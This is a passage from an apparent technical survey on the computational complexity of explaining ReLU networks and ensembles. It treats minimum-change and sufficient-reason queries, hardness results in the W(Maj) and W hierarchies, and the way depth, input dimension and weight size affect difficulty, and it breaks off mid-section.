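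In the triangle example, the network has one clause neuron per edge. If the output neuron applies the step function to ½ − sum, the class changes only when the chosen nodes touch all three edges, which takes two flips. If it uses 1 − sum instead, one edge may remain untouched, so one flip is enough. The two networks differ in one bias, but on general graphs this difference can change the problem's parameterized complexity. Finding k nodes that touch every edge is FPT, while Fellows and colleagues prove that finding k nodes that touch more than half of the edges is W[1]-complete.

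Fellows and colleagues also consider a version with arbitrary sets instead of edges, where the task is to find k elements that hit more than half of the sets. A network with one hidden layer can express this problem in the same way, with a clause neuron for each set. They left open whether the problem belongs to any level of the W-hierarchy. Placing the minimum change problem for networks with one hidden layer in some W[t] would also settle that question.

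### Circuits of majority gates

Barceló and colleagues avoid this obstacle by using a hierarchy with counting built in, which they write as W(Maj). Fellows, Hermelin and colleagues (2008) introduced it in *A purely democratic characterization of W[1]*. The hierarchy's circuits contain only majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A signal may enter the same gate several times and is counted each time.

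A majority gate is small if it has at most three inputs and large otherwise. The weft of a circuit is the greatest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. Weighted satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a given circuit outputs 1 for some input with exactly k ones. The class W(Maj)[t] contains every problem that translates into weighted satisfiability for majority circuits of constant depth and weft at most t. The translation must run in FPT time, and the new k may depend only on the old one. W[t] has the same definition, but with AND, OR and NOT gates instead of majority gates.

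Majority gates can replace AND, OR and NOT gates. A majority gate computes the OR of n signals if it also receives n constant 1s, and their AND if it also receives n − 1 constant 0s. Majority gates can also compute negation because the number of 1s among the inputs is known in advance. Without that, negation would be impossible, since changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change a majority from 1 to 0. Suppose exactly two of five inputs are 1. To negate x₁, a gate takes the other four inputs and two constant 1s. If x₁ = 0, four of the gate's six inputs are 1 and it outputs 1, but if x₁ = 1, only three are 1 and it outputs 0.

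With these replacements, Fellows and colleagues prove that W[t] is contained in W(Maj)[t] for every t, and that W[1] and W(Maj)[1] are equal. They conjecture that W(Maj)[t] is strictly larger for t > 1. *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (2014), a list of research challenges, still includes the relation between the two hierarchies as an open question and calls for accessible complete problems for W(Maj).

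The circuits of Barceló and colleagues have no constant inputs, but the two theorems still hold because Fellows and colleagues also show how extra variables can replace the constants in the hardness proofs.

### From majority circuits to ReLU networks

Barceló and colleagues' main result on depth, Proposition 11, bounds the complexity of the minimum-change problem from below and above. For every t ≥ 1, the problem with parameter k is W(Maj)[t]-hard for networks with 3t + 3 layers and is in W(Maj)[3t + 7]. They count the output neuron as a layer, so these networks have 3t + 2 hidden layers. The networks must also have short weights, meaning that the number of decimal digits in each weight and bias grows at most logarithmically with the number of neurons. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had used parameterized complexity to separate shallow from deep networks before.

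The lower bound requires turning circuits into networks. A majority gate with n inputs, s of which are 1, becomes the difference of two ReLU neurons:

relu(s − ⌊n/2⌋) − relu(s − ⌊n/2⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For n = 5 this is relu(s − 2) − relu(s − 3), which is 0 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 1 for s = 3, 4, 5. The subtraction does not need a layer of its own, because the neurons in the next layer can take the two values with weights +1 and −1. A majority circuit of depth d thus becomes a network with d layers, including the output neuron.

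This is not enough by itself, because W(Maj)[t] limits only the number of large gates on a path. A circuit of weft 1 can have one large gate and fifty small ones on the same path, but the number of layers in the network must depend only on t. Barceló and colleagues therefore compress the small gates, using techniques that Fellows and others developed for circuits.

The construction groups connected small gates. Any two groups on the same path have a large gate between them, so a path with at most t large gates meets at most t + 1 groups. In a circuit of constant depth d, each group has at most 3ᵈ inputs, which is also a constant. An OR of ANDs without negations can therefore compute the group's function, and these two levels of gates replace the group. A path then has at most 2(t + 1) levels from the groups, t from the original large gates and one from an added output gate, for a total of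 at most 3t + 3.

The ANDs and ORs must be majority gates without constants. The last gate has two inputs, the old output and a new input u, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. For the final output to be 1, u must therefore be 1, so it can serve as the constant 1 everywhere else.

For the ANDs, Barceló and colleagues add spare inputs and use the limit on the number of ones. Suppose k = 2 and a gate should compute the AND of a and b. The gate receives a and b three times each and five spare inputs once each, making eleven in total. It needs six ones. If a and b are both 1, they supply six. If only one of them is 1, it supplies three and the spare inputs add at most two, since no more than two ones are left once u is 1.

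The last step turns a satisfying input into a change of class. It adds another feature, and the network outputs class 1 only if this feature is 1 and the circuit outputs 1, so the all-zeros input is in class 0. A solution of the circuit then gives a set of features to flip from 0 to 1. The minimum change problem allows fewer flips than the limit, while the circuit problem requires an exact number of ones, but this difference doesn't matter because changing more inputs to 1 never makes a majority circuit output 0. In total, the parameter rises from k to k + 2.

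### From ReLU networks to majority circuits

The upper bound requires the opposite translation, which relies on the weights being short. A majority gate outputs only 0 or 1, but a ReLU neuron can output large numbers. Barceló and colleagues first multiply the weights and biases by positive factors that make them all whole numbers without changing the class. For a whole number z, relu(z) equals the number of positive whole numbers j with z ≥ j. One can therefore replace a ReLU neuron with several copies that use step functions, where copy j outputs 1 exactly when z ≥ j.

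In the example network with s = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃, the maximum value of relu(s − 8) is 7 and that of relu(8 − s) is 8, so fifteen step neurons replace them, seven for the first and eight for the second. For the input (0,0,0), the eight step neurons for relu(8 − s) all output 1 and the other seven output 0, so the next layer receives the same sum as before.

For a network with ℓ layers, Barceló and colleagues bound the number of copies per neuron by ((D + 1)CL)^ℓ, where D is the size of the largest layer, C is the largest absolute value of a weight or bias, and L is their common denominator. If the weights and biases have logarithmically many digits, C and L are at most polynomial in the number of neurons, so the bound is polynomial for each fixed ℓ. Even so, for D = 100, C = 10 and L = 1, the bound is about one million with two layers and about 10¹⁸ with six. Without this limit on digits, the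 bound would be exponential even for two layers.

After this step the network consists of threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum with a fixed number. A theorem by Mikael Goldmann and Marek Karpinski then gives a majority circuit with only one more level. As *Computing Majority by Constant Depth Majority Circuits with Low Fan-in Gates* (2016) summarizes it, majority circuits of depth d + 1 and polynomial size can compute anything that threshold circuits of depth d and polynomial size can.

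Three further additions adapt the circuit to the problem:

- A new bottom layer has inputs that mark which features to flip. Where the original feature is 0, it passes the mark on, and where it is 1, it passes on 1 minus the mark.
- A change may flip fewer than k features, so Barceló and colleagues add k − 1 spare inputs to take up the remaining ones. Another layer at the top checks that at least k inputs are 1.
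- The theorem of Goldmann and Karpinski assumes that negated inputs are available. Majority gates supply them with the counting trick described earlier, at the cost of one more level of large gates.

The theorem adds one more level, so a network with ℓ layers becomes a circuit of weft ℓ + 4. For ℓ = 3t + 3, this gives the bound 3t + 7.

### Five hidden layers against thirty-five

The two bounds leave a wide range for each depth:

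| Hidden layers | Hard for | Contained in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | W(Maj)[1] | W(Maj)[10] |
| 8 | W(Maj)[2] | W(Maj)[13] |
| 32 | W(Maj)[10] | W(Maj)[37] |
| 35 | W(Maj)[11] | W(Maj)[40] |

Networks with 5 and 8 hidden layers might be equally hard, since both problems could be complete for the same level between 2 and 10. The bounds show a gap only when the lower bound for the deeper networks is above the upper bound for the shallower ones. The upper bound for 3t + 3 layers is level 3t + 7, so the deeper networks must be hard for level 3t + 8. The lower bound guarantees this at 3(3t + 8) + 3 = 9t + 27 layers. For t = 1, the gap is between networks with 6 and 36 layers, which have 5 and 35 hidden layers.

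By Proposition 12 of Barceló and colleagues, if every level of the W(Maj)-hierarchy is strictly larger than the one below, finding a minimum change is strictly harder for networks with 9t + 27 layers than for those with 3t + 3. Their upper bound holds for any number of layers, so the same calculation works for other depths. Networks with h hidden layers are easier than networks with 3h + 20, so one hidden layer is easier than 23. Repeating the step from 5 hidden layers gives 35, 125, 395 and so on, so the difficulty never levels off as depth increases.

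The deeper networks are "harder" in the sense that no FPT-time translation can turn every question about them into a question about the shallower ones while keeping the new k bounded by a function of the old k. In particular, no polynomial-time procedure could convert every network with 35 hidden layers and short weights into an equivalent one with 5 hidden layers and short weights. But the proposition does not prove a gap in running time. Brute force needs about nᵏ runs at both depths, and the best possible algorithms for both could also be about equally slow.

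Each number of layers defines a separate problem, and the parameter in all of them is k, not depth. Finding a minimum change is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so keeping a network shallow doesn't make the problem easy when k is large. The W[2]-hardness shows that keeping it shallow probably doesn't make the problem FPT when k is small, either.

Adding layers never makes the problem easier, because the extra layers can copy values. So if the problem is harder with 35 hidden layers than with 5, at least one of the 30 added layers must increase the difficulty. Neither the proposition nor its proof shows which one, so they give no reason to prefer a network with 5 hidden layers to one with 6 or 10.

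The exact numbers depend on the construction, and removing two unnecessary layers improves them. The layer that marks the flips is unnecessary because replacing x by 1 − x in a weighted sum changes only the sign of a weight and the bias. The layer that checks for at least k ones is unnecessary because weighted satisfiability already fixes the number at k. Without these layers, the problem for networks with 5 hidden layers is in W(Maj)[8], and 29 hidden layers, still far more than 5, are enough for a gap.

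The assumption that the hierarchy is strict deserves some caution. For the two lowest levels, it follows from the more familiar assumption that W[1] and W[2] differ, because W(Maj)[1] equals W[1] and W(Maj)[2] contains W[2]. The comparison between 5 and 35 hidden layers uses levels 10 and 11, where this argument fails because W(Maj)[10] might already contain W[11]. Researchers have also studied W(Maj) much less than the W-hierarchy, so there is less indirect evidence that its levels differ.

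Accepting a change that is only close to the minimum does not in general make the problem easy for shallow networks. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports an earlier result by Weng and colleagues for ReLU networks with n neurons. Any polynomial-time algorithm for finding the closest input with a different output can return one that is roughly ln n times as far away as necessary. The paper adds a stronger result for a common formulation that minimizes a weighted combination of prediction error and size of the change. For discrete inputs and any polynomial p, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor 2^p(n) of the best, even for simple networks, unless P = NP.

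### Why sufficient reasons behave differently

Barceló and colleagues prove the gap in difficulty between shallow and deeper networks only for finding a minimum change. In their abstract, they write that this suggests shallow networks are more interpretable, but their method does not extend to every query.

For the minimum sufficient reason, the natural parameter is k, the number of features in the reason. Even at k = 0, deciding whether the empty set is sufficient is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer. Finding a minimum change is trivial at k = 0 and takes n runs of the network at k = 1.

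Every problem in the W(Maj)-hierarchy can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed k, because one can try all inputs with the required number of ones. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is therefore outside the hierarchy unless P = NP, even for networks with one hidden layer, so the hierarchy provides no upper bound for shallow networks that a lower bound for deep ones could exceed.

Checking a given sufficient reason is also hard if the parameter is the number of fixed features, because the case with no fixed features is already coNP-hard. If the parameter is the number j of free features, the check takes 2ʲ runs of the network and is FPT at every depth. With 20 free features, it takes about a million runs, whether the network has one hidden layer or thirty-five. Each run takes longer in a deeper network, but only in proportion to the network's size.

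## Depth when the inputs are real numbers

Until now every feature has been 0 or 1, so an algorithm could try all values of the free features. Incomes, ages and blood pressures are closer to real numbers, and even one free real-valued feature has infinitely many possible values. An algorithm then has to account for how the output behaves between the points it tries, and the number of hidden layers affects how much computation this takes.

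### From a candidate reason to a smaller network

To check a candidate set of features, we fix them at their values in the given input. In each neuron of the first hidden layer, each fixed value times its weight is a constant that we can add to the bias. This leaves a network with the same hidden layers but only the free features as inputs. In the example network with s = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃, fixing x₁ = 1 turns relu(s − 8) into relu(5x₂ + 7x₃ − 5). The candidate fails exactly when some values of the free features make the smaller network output the other class.

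Allowing real values can change which sets are sufficient. For the input (0,0,0), {x₁} was sufficient because 5x₂ + 7x₃ never equals 8 when both features are 0 or 1. If they can take any value between 0 and 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3/7 give 8, so {x₁} is no longer sufficient. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons are now the three pairs of features, so x₃ has become relevant.

Researchers who verify networks study two forms of the question about the smaller network. In reachability, they check whether some input that meets given linear conditions produces an output that meets others. In positivity, they check whether any real input vector x gives f(x) > 0, where f is the sum that goes into the final step function.

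A method for checking sufficient reasons would also decide positivity. We feed −f instead of f into the step function, which then outputs 0 exactly when f(x) > 0. We run this network on any one input. If f is positive there, we have the answer. Otherwise the input is in class 1, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for that decision exactly when f is positive nowhere.

Positivity allows all real numbers as inputs, whereas features such as age or income have limits. For networks without biases, these limits usually don't matter. Multiplying the input by a positive number λ also multiplies the output by λ, so if f is positive at some point, it is also positive at points as close to the origin as we like. To move such a point near another point c, we replace x by x − c, which only changes the biases of the first hidden layer. Hardness results for networks without biases therefore carry over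 to every input range that contains a small ball, such as all vectors with entries between 0 and 1. This condition excludes features that take only whole numbers, including yes/no features. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove hardness under the same condition on the range for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

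### Reachability with one hidden layer

The clause neurons used for yes/no features do not work for real inputs. No true/false assignment satisfies all four of the clauses x₁ ∨ x₂, x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ and ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, but at x₁ = x₂ = ½ the literals in each clause add up to 1. Every clause neuron then outputs 0, as if its clause were true.

Sälzer and Lange (2022) solve this in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* by adding two neurons per feature, whose outputs, relu(½ − x) and relu(x − ½), sum to the distance of x from ½. For x between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. The network adds up the distances for all n features and subtracts the outputs of the clause neurons. The result y is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. In the example with four clauses, n/2 is 1. The point (½, ½) gives y = 0, and each of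 the four assignments also gives y = 0 because each makes exactly one clause false.

Reachability is therefore NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Because y cannot exceed n/2, applying the step function to y − n/2 gives class 1 exactly at the satisfying assignments. The input with all features at ½ is in class 0, so checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for it is coNP-hard.

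Sälzer and Lange also close a gap in an earlier proof that reachability is in NP. That proof relied on guessing a suitable input, but did not show that some suitable input has a short enough description. They instead guess which neurons are active, meaning that their weighted sum is not negative. With this choice fixed, the network is linear, so a suitable input can be found in polynomial time by linear programming, which optimizes a linear function under linear inequalities.

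Reachability also remains NP-hard when the network has very few different weights. This holds if all weights and biases are −c, 0 or d, for any positive c and d, and even if they are all −c or c. However, these results use networks with six hidden layers and many outputs, and the two-value result also requires equations that link the inputs. The results therefore do not transfer directly to sufficient reasons, where there is a single output and the free features vary independently.

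### Selecting nodes with a few real inputs

In these proofs the number of inputs grows with the formula, so the problem might still be easy with only a few free features. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this is unlikely. They take the input dimension d (here, the number of free features) as the parameter and prove that positivity is W[ℓ−1]-hard for networks with ℓ layers including the output layer, which means W[h]-hard for h hidden layers. Each added hidden layer raises this bound by one level, whereas the W(Maj) bound for the minimum change rises by one level for every three added.

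For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues start from Multicolored Clique. This is the Clique problem on a graph whose nodes have k colours, and the clique must contain exactly one node of each colour. The network may have only about k inputs, however large the graph is. They therefore give every node a whole number and use one real input per colour. An input selects a node when its value is close to that node's number.

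For a node with number w, three hidden neurons produce a spike:

relu(8(x − w) + 1) − relu(16(x − w)) + relu(8(x − w) − 1).

This is 1 at x = w and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. For an edge between nodes with the numbers v and w, three more neurons produce a similar spike as a function of the sum of the two inputs, which peaks at v + w and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4. The output neuron adds up all the spikes.

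Suppose the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the only blue node 13. The edges are 1–4, 2–8, 1–13 and 4–13. The input (1,4,13) hits three node spikes and three edge spikes, because 5, 14 and 17 are all sums of connected nodes, so the total is 6. The input (2,8,13) hits three node spikes but only one edge spike, so the total is 4. The numbers must form a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum. If the red nodes were 1 and 2 and the green nodes 3 and 4, then 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both equal 5, and the network could not distinguish the two pairs.

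In general, the total can reach k + k(k − 1)/2, with 1 from each colour and 1 from each pair of colours. If the total is less than 1 below this maximum, the input must have a positive node spike for every colour and a positive edge spike for every pair. Every input value is then within 1/8 of a node number, so the sum for each pair is within 1/4 of the sum of its two node numbers. Because different pairs of nodes have different whole-number sums, the edge spike can be positive only if the two nodes are connected, so the selected nodes form a clique. A bias at the output, −5 in the example, makes the maximum output 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 if there is none.

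Each hidden neuron has at most two non-zero input weights, and all weights and biases grow at most polynomially with the size of the graph. Froese and colleagues conclude that sparse, small weights do not make the problem easier with one hidden layer. They also remove the biases by adding one input, so the hardness also holds for bounded ranges.

With more hidden layers, the network can evaluate formulas. Each of the k inputs now holds the index of a variable that should be true, and the first hidden layer uses spikes to turn these indices into yes/no values. Each later hidden layer computes one level of ORs or ANDs, and the output neuron computes the last level. For an OR, the network caps the sum of the OR's inputs at 1, using relu(sum) − relu(sum − 1). For an AND of m inputs, it uses relu(sum − m + 1) − relu(sum − m).

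A single hidden layer was enough to express Dominating Set when each node had its own yes/no feature. When the inputs are instead k real values that hold the numbers of the chosen nodes, the network needs an additional hidden layer to decode them before it can test whether each node or one of its neighbours was chosen.

For an even number of hidden layers, Froese and colleagues use formulas without negation. Setting more variables to true never makes such a formula false, so two inputs can safely select the same variable. For an odd number of hidden layers, starting at three, they use formulas in which every variable is negated. Selecting the same variable twice could then satisfy the formula with fewer than k true variables, so they add neurons that check whether the inputs are at least about 1 apart.

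### Counting linear regions

An algorithm can decide positivity by dividing the input space into regions on which the network is linear. A neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off where its weighted sum is 0, which is a line for two inputs and a hyperplane in general. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes create O(nᵈ) regions, meaning at most a constant times nᵈ for fixed d. The first layer is linear within each region, so the neurons of the second layer also switch along hyperplanes there and cut the region into O(nᵈ) smaller ones. Each later hidden layer does the same, so a network with ℓ layers and n neurons in each hidden layer has O(n^((ℓ−1)d)) linear regions.

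Froese and colleagues show how to enumerate the regions in time n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the input size. For each region, a linear program finds the largest value of f. Limits on the features simply add more inequalities to the linear program, so the method can check sufficient reasons for bounded ranges too. For 100 neurons in each hidden layer, repeated cutting gives these upper bounds:

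| Free features | Regions, one hidden layer | Regions, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10,201 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 25.5 million |
| 3 | 166,751 | 27.8 billion |

The procedure for finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason frees one feature at a time. It starts at the first row and moves down whenever it can free a feature. If it ends with a reason of 5 features out of 100, its last checks leave about 95 free. Enumeration becomes infeasible long before that many features are free, even with one hidden layer.

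Froese and colleagues rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to show that no method can do much better. ETH states that no algorithm solves satisfiability with three literals per clause and n variables in time 2^(o(n)), where the exponent o(n) grows less than proportionally to n. This rules out a time of 2^(√n), for example, but not 2^(n/100). ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP and also implies that FPT and W[1] differ.

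Under the ETH, no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time ρ(k) · n^(o(k)), for any computable function ρ. The reduction turns the search for a clique of size k into a network with about k inputs, so no algorithm decides positivity in time ρ(d) · N^(o(d)), where d is the number of inputs and N is the length of the input in bits. This holds for any fixed number of hidden layers, including one. It also holds for approximating the maximum over a bounded range within any fixed factor, because such an estimate is enough to tell whether the maximum is positive.

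Froese and colleagues therefore call enumeration "essentially optimal". This means only that the exponent must grow in proportion to d. With 100 neurons in one hidden layer and ten free features, nᵈ is 10²⁰, while n^(d/5) is only 10,000. The ETH does not rule out an n^(d/5) algorithm, and Froese and colleagues leave open whether n^(cd) is possible for some c below 1.

### One free feature and many layers

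When the number of hidden layers is fixed and only one feature is free, enumeration takes polynomial time. But if the depth is unlimited, positivity is NP-hard even with one input.

The proof encodes k choices as the digits of one number. Suppose there are ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and the input is 472. For each multiple of 100 from 100 to 900, the first hidden layer has two neurons that together output 1 if a whole-number input is at least that multiple and 0 otherwise. Four of the pairs output 1, so the first digit is 4, and subtracting 400 leaves 72. The next layer does the same with multiples of 10. After three hidden layers the network has the digits 4, 7 and 2, and further layers evaluate the formula with these three variables set to true. An input between two whole numbers can produce fractional digits, but if the formula has no solution, the output of these further layers is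 never positive, whatever real numbers they receive.

The number of hidden layers is k plus the number of levels in the formula. Froese and colleagues show W[t]-hardness for every t when the parameter is the number of layers. Under the ETH, no algorithm runs in time ρ(ℓ) · N^(o(ℓ)), so the exponent must grow in proportion to the depth.

The result also makes it harder to check whether a feature is necessary. For a yes/no feature, one can flip it and run the network once more. For a real-valued feature, one has to find out whether any of its values changes the class while all other features stay the same. This is the case with one free feature, so deciding necessity is NP-hard for networks of unlimited depth. Restricting the feature to a bounded range does not make the problem easier, because the digits always form a number below a known bound and one can rescale the input to fit the range.

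Depth and dimension also increase each other's effect on the difficulty. The proof can spread 100 choices over ten inputs with ten digits each, and ten hidden layers decode all the inputs in parallel. With this construction, Froese and colleagues rule out even an algorithm with an exponent proportional to ℓ + d. The product of depth and dimension in the enumeration algorithm's exponent is therefore unavoidable in general, up to a constant factor.

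These networks are wide, because each decoding layer has two neurons for every possible non-zero digit. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that much narrower networks are enough for hardness. For a single input between 0 and 1, deciding whether the output can meet a given linear condition is NP-complete at width 4. They write an assignment as a base-4 number that contains only the digits 1 and 3. This leaves gaps between the valid numbers, where the continuous function computed by the network can change gradually. A continuous function could not extract ordinary binary digits, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½. A width-2 part of the network outputs 0 only close to the 2ⁿ valid numbers, which prevents other inputs from passing as assignments. The problem takes polynomial time at width 1, and its complexity at widths 2 and 3 is open.

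### Questions that become harder with a second hidden layer

Deciding positivity is already W[1]-hard with one hidden layer, whereas deciding injectivity is in FPT with one hidden layer but not with two. A network is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove that deciding injectivity for one ReLU layer is coNP-complete, but can be done in (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in the input size, where d is the number of network inputs. For three inputs the first factor is 64, however many neurons there are.

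The algorithm searches for a region in which the active neurons have fewer than d linearly independent weight vectors. In such a region, the input can move in some direction without changing the output. At each step, the algorithm finds at most d + 1 neurons, at least one of which must be active in the region it is searching for, and tries each one. Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets, guarantees that d + 1 are enough. Every step adds an independent weight vector, so there are at most d steps.

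With two or more hidden layers, this shortcut no longer exists unless FPT = W[1]. Froese and colleagues take a network that computes f and add an input t and another hidden layer. The new network outputs x together with

t − 2 relu(t) + 2 relu(t − f(x)).

If f(x) is positive, then t = f(x) and t = −f(x) both give −f(x), so the network is not injective. If f(x) is 0 or negative, the expression always increases with t. Deciding whether the network is injective therefore also decides whether f is positive anywhere. For every h ≥ 2, deciding whether a network with h hidden layers is *not* injective is W[h−1]-hard.

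Injectivity is a property of the whole network and does not explain a decision. A question closer to the sufficient-reason query is whether a set of features fixes the exact output, such as a risk score, and not only the class. To check this, we fix those features at their values in the given input and subtract that input's score from the output. The set fixes the output exactly when the resulting network outputs 0 everywhere. With one hidden layer, this check takes polynomial time if the free features can take all real values. Each neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, and the output can be constant only if the bends along each hyperplane cancel out, which an algorithm can check one hyperplane at a time.

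With two hidden layers, the check is coNP-hard, and it is not FPT in d unless FPT = W[1]. The proof takes a network f with one hidden layer and adds a neuron that computes relu(f(x)). The new network's output is nonzero somewhere exactly when f is positive somewhere. Under standard assumptions, then, checking this stricter kind of reason is harder with two hidden layers than with one.

For positivity itself, the lower bound in the W-hierarchy rises with each hidden layer, but no matching upper bound is known, so nobody has proved that two fixed depths differ in difficulty by this measure. Froese and colleagues ask whether positivity with ℓ layers is complete for W[ℓ−1]. If it is, and the levels of the hierarchy differ, then some networks cannot be converted in FPT time into equivalent ones with one layer fewer.

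For one hidden layer, they can show only that positivity is in W[P], a class that is defined like W[t] but without a limit on circuit depth, and that contains the whole W-hierarchy. They do not know whether the problem belongs to any fixed level of the hierarchy, or whether it is W[2]-hard. With two hidden layers, even membership in W[P] is open. As a first step, they suggest trying to place the case of one hidden layer in a hierarchy built from threshold gates, which can add up many inputs as neurons do.

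## Number of neurons and layer width: where algorithms exist and where they fail

Many networks in the hardness proofs are wide. The clause construction needs one neuron per clause, and the digit-decoding network needs two neurons per non-zero digit. Limiting the number of hidden layers does not exclude such networks, so the next step is to limit the number of neurons, either in total or per layer. With yes/no features, this helps only if the weights are also small.

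### Two neurons with large weights

The example network outputs 1 exactly when 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃ = 8. The same design works for any positive whole numbers z₁, …, zₙ and any positive target T. Let s = z₁x₁ + … + zₙxₙ. The two hidden neurons compute relu(s − T) and relu(T − s), and the output neuron applies the step function to ½ minus their sum, so the network outputs 1 exactly when s = T.

Deciding whether some of the numbers add up to T is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. The all-zeros input has s = 0 and is in class 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason for this decision exactly when no selection of the numbers adds up to T, so checking a sufficient reason is coNP-hard for networks with only two hidden neurons. Finding a minimum change is NP-hard for the same networks, because flipping features of the all-zeros input selects numbers, and the class changes only when the selected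 numbers add up to T. Further layers of two neurons can copy the hidden values, so both problems are hard at width 2 for every depth.

Both problems are easy when the network has a single hidden neuron. The class depends only on whether one weighted sum is above or below a threshold, so the network is equivalent to a perceptron, and sorting the features solves both.

The proof depends on large weights. One can solve subset sum by going through the numbers one at a time and keeping a list of all the sums reached so far. For 3, 5 and 7, the list starts as {0}, then becomes {0, 3}, then {0, 3, 5, 8}. Sums above the target T can be dropped, so the list never needs more than T + 1 entries. With 100 numbers and T = 10,000, this takes about a million steps. But if the numbers have thirty digits, the list can double with every number.

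The proof also depends on yes/no features. If the features can instead take any value between 0 and 1, a network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N patterns of active and inactive neurons, and for each pattern a linear program can decide whether some input produces it and belongs to the other class. Two neurons require only four linear programs, which take polynomial time even if the weights have many digits. For real-valued features, checking a sufficient reason is therefore FPT in the total number of hidden neurons. Froese and colleagues write that keeping the number of linear regions small requires very specific assumptions about the network's structure. Limiting the total number of neurons is such an assumption, but limiting only the width is not enough because a narrow network can still have many layers.

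### Small ensembles of linear classifiers and of trees

The subset sum argument also applies to ensembles, which are sets of models that vote on the class. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles of linear classifiers, among others. A linear classifier is a perceptron, so an ensemble of them is a network with one hidden layer whose neurons use the step function instead of ReLU.

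Their proof needs two classifiers, which apply the step function to T − ½ − s and to s − T − ½. If s differs from T, exactly one votes 1, and the input is in class 1 because a tie counts as class 1. If s = T, both vote 0 and the input is in class 0. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and T = 8, the input (0,0,0) gets one vote and is in class 1. For (1,1,0), s = 8, so both classifiers apply the step function to −½ and the input is in class 0. The classes are the reverse of those in the ReLU network, but the question is the same.

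Bassan and colleagues prove that the minimum sufficient reason problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard with five classifiers. They start from a version of subset sum with two lists of numbers, where the task is to decide whether one can select numbers from the first list so that no selection from the second brings the total to T. Suppose the first list is 1, 2, the second is 4, 6, and T = 8. Selecting only 2 from the first list fails because 2 + 6 = 8, but selecting only 1 works because the possible totals are 1, 5, 7 and 11.

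Bassan and colleagues turn this into a question about an input by giving each number a feature and setting all features to 1, so that fixing a feature selects its number. One complication is that a reason of limited size might use features from the second list. Another is that the features it leaves free in the first list can still take the value 1. To handle both, they pad the first list so that one can always select exactly k numbers. They then multiply every number by 2n + 1, where n is the number of features, add 1 to those in the first list, and change the target to (2n + 1)T + k. The remainder when the total is divided by 2n + 1 counts the selected numbers from the first list, so the total cannot equal the target if a free feature adds another number from that list.

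Two of the five classifiers test whether the total differs from the target. The third votes 1 if at least k features from the first list are 1, the fourth always votes 1, and the fifth votes 1 only for the all-ones input. For every other input, a majority votes 1 only if the total differs from the target and at least k features from the first list are 1. A sufficient reason with k features must guarantee the second condition, so it has to consist of k features from the first list.

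Three ReLU neurons are enough for the same purpose. They compute relu(s − T), relu(T − s) and relu(k − c), where T is the new target and c is the number of features from the first list that equal 1. The output neuron adds the first two values, subtracts M times the third, subtracts ½ and applies the step function. If M is larger than any possible distance between s and T, the class is 1 exactly when s ≠ T and c ≥ k.

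Small ensembles of decision trees are much easier:

| Query | Fixed number of trees | Linear classifiers needed for hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | 2 |
| Minimum change | polynomial | 2 |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-hard with 1 tree | 5, for Σ₂ᵖ-hardness |
| Counting completions | polynomial | 1 |
| SHAP score | polynomial | 1 |

With three trees of 100 leaves each, every input reaches one of at most a million combinations of leaves. Each combination fixes some features and leaves the others free, so an algorithm can check for every combination whether it is possible and how the trees vote. Two linear classifiers have only four combinations of votes, but deciding whether any yes/no input produces a given combination is already hard. In the subset sum proof, both classifiers can vote 0 on the same input only if some of the numbers add up to T.

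The algorithm for trees takes about mᵏ steps for k trees with m leaves each. Bassan and colleagues show that checking sufficient reasons is coW[1]-hard, so an FPT algorithm for the parameter k is unlikely. If the number of leaves per tree is also limited, mᵏ depends only on the parameter and most of these queries become FPT. Finding a minimum sufficient reason remains harder, but fixing the number of trees still simplifies it. One can list all minimal sets of features that could change the class, then use a solver for NP problems to find the smallest set that shares a feature with each of them.

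Using many small models does not make decisions easier to explain. A clause with three literals depends on only three features, so enough models of constant size can encode any formula made of such clauses. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter.

Counting and computing SHAP values take polynomial time for a single linear classifier with weights written in unary, but both problems remain #P-hard for ensembles of unlimited size with such weights. Explanation is therefore still hard if only the number of neurons or only the size of the weights is limited.

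### Small weights and few neurons in the first hidden layer

If both restrictions hold, the list of sums from the subset sum algorithm stays short. Each neuron in the first hidden layer depends on the features only through its weighted sum. Two inputs that produce the same sums in all first-layer neurons therefore get the same class, however many layers follow. An algorithm can treat such inputs as one.

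For a BNN with n features and W neurons in its first hidden layer, the algorithm goes through the features one at a time and keeps every combination of W sums it can reach. A fixed feature adds its contribution to each sum, and a free feature splits every combination into two, one for −1 and one for +1. When two combinations are equal, the algorithm keeps only one.

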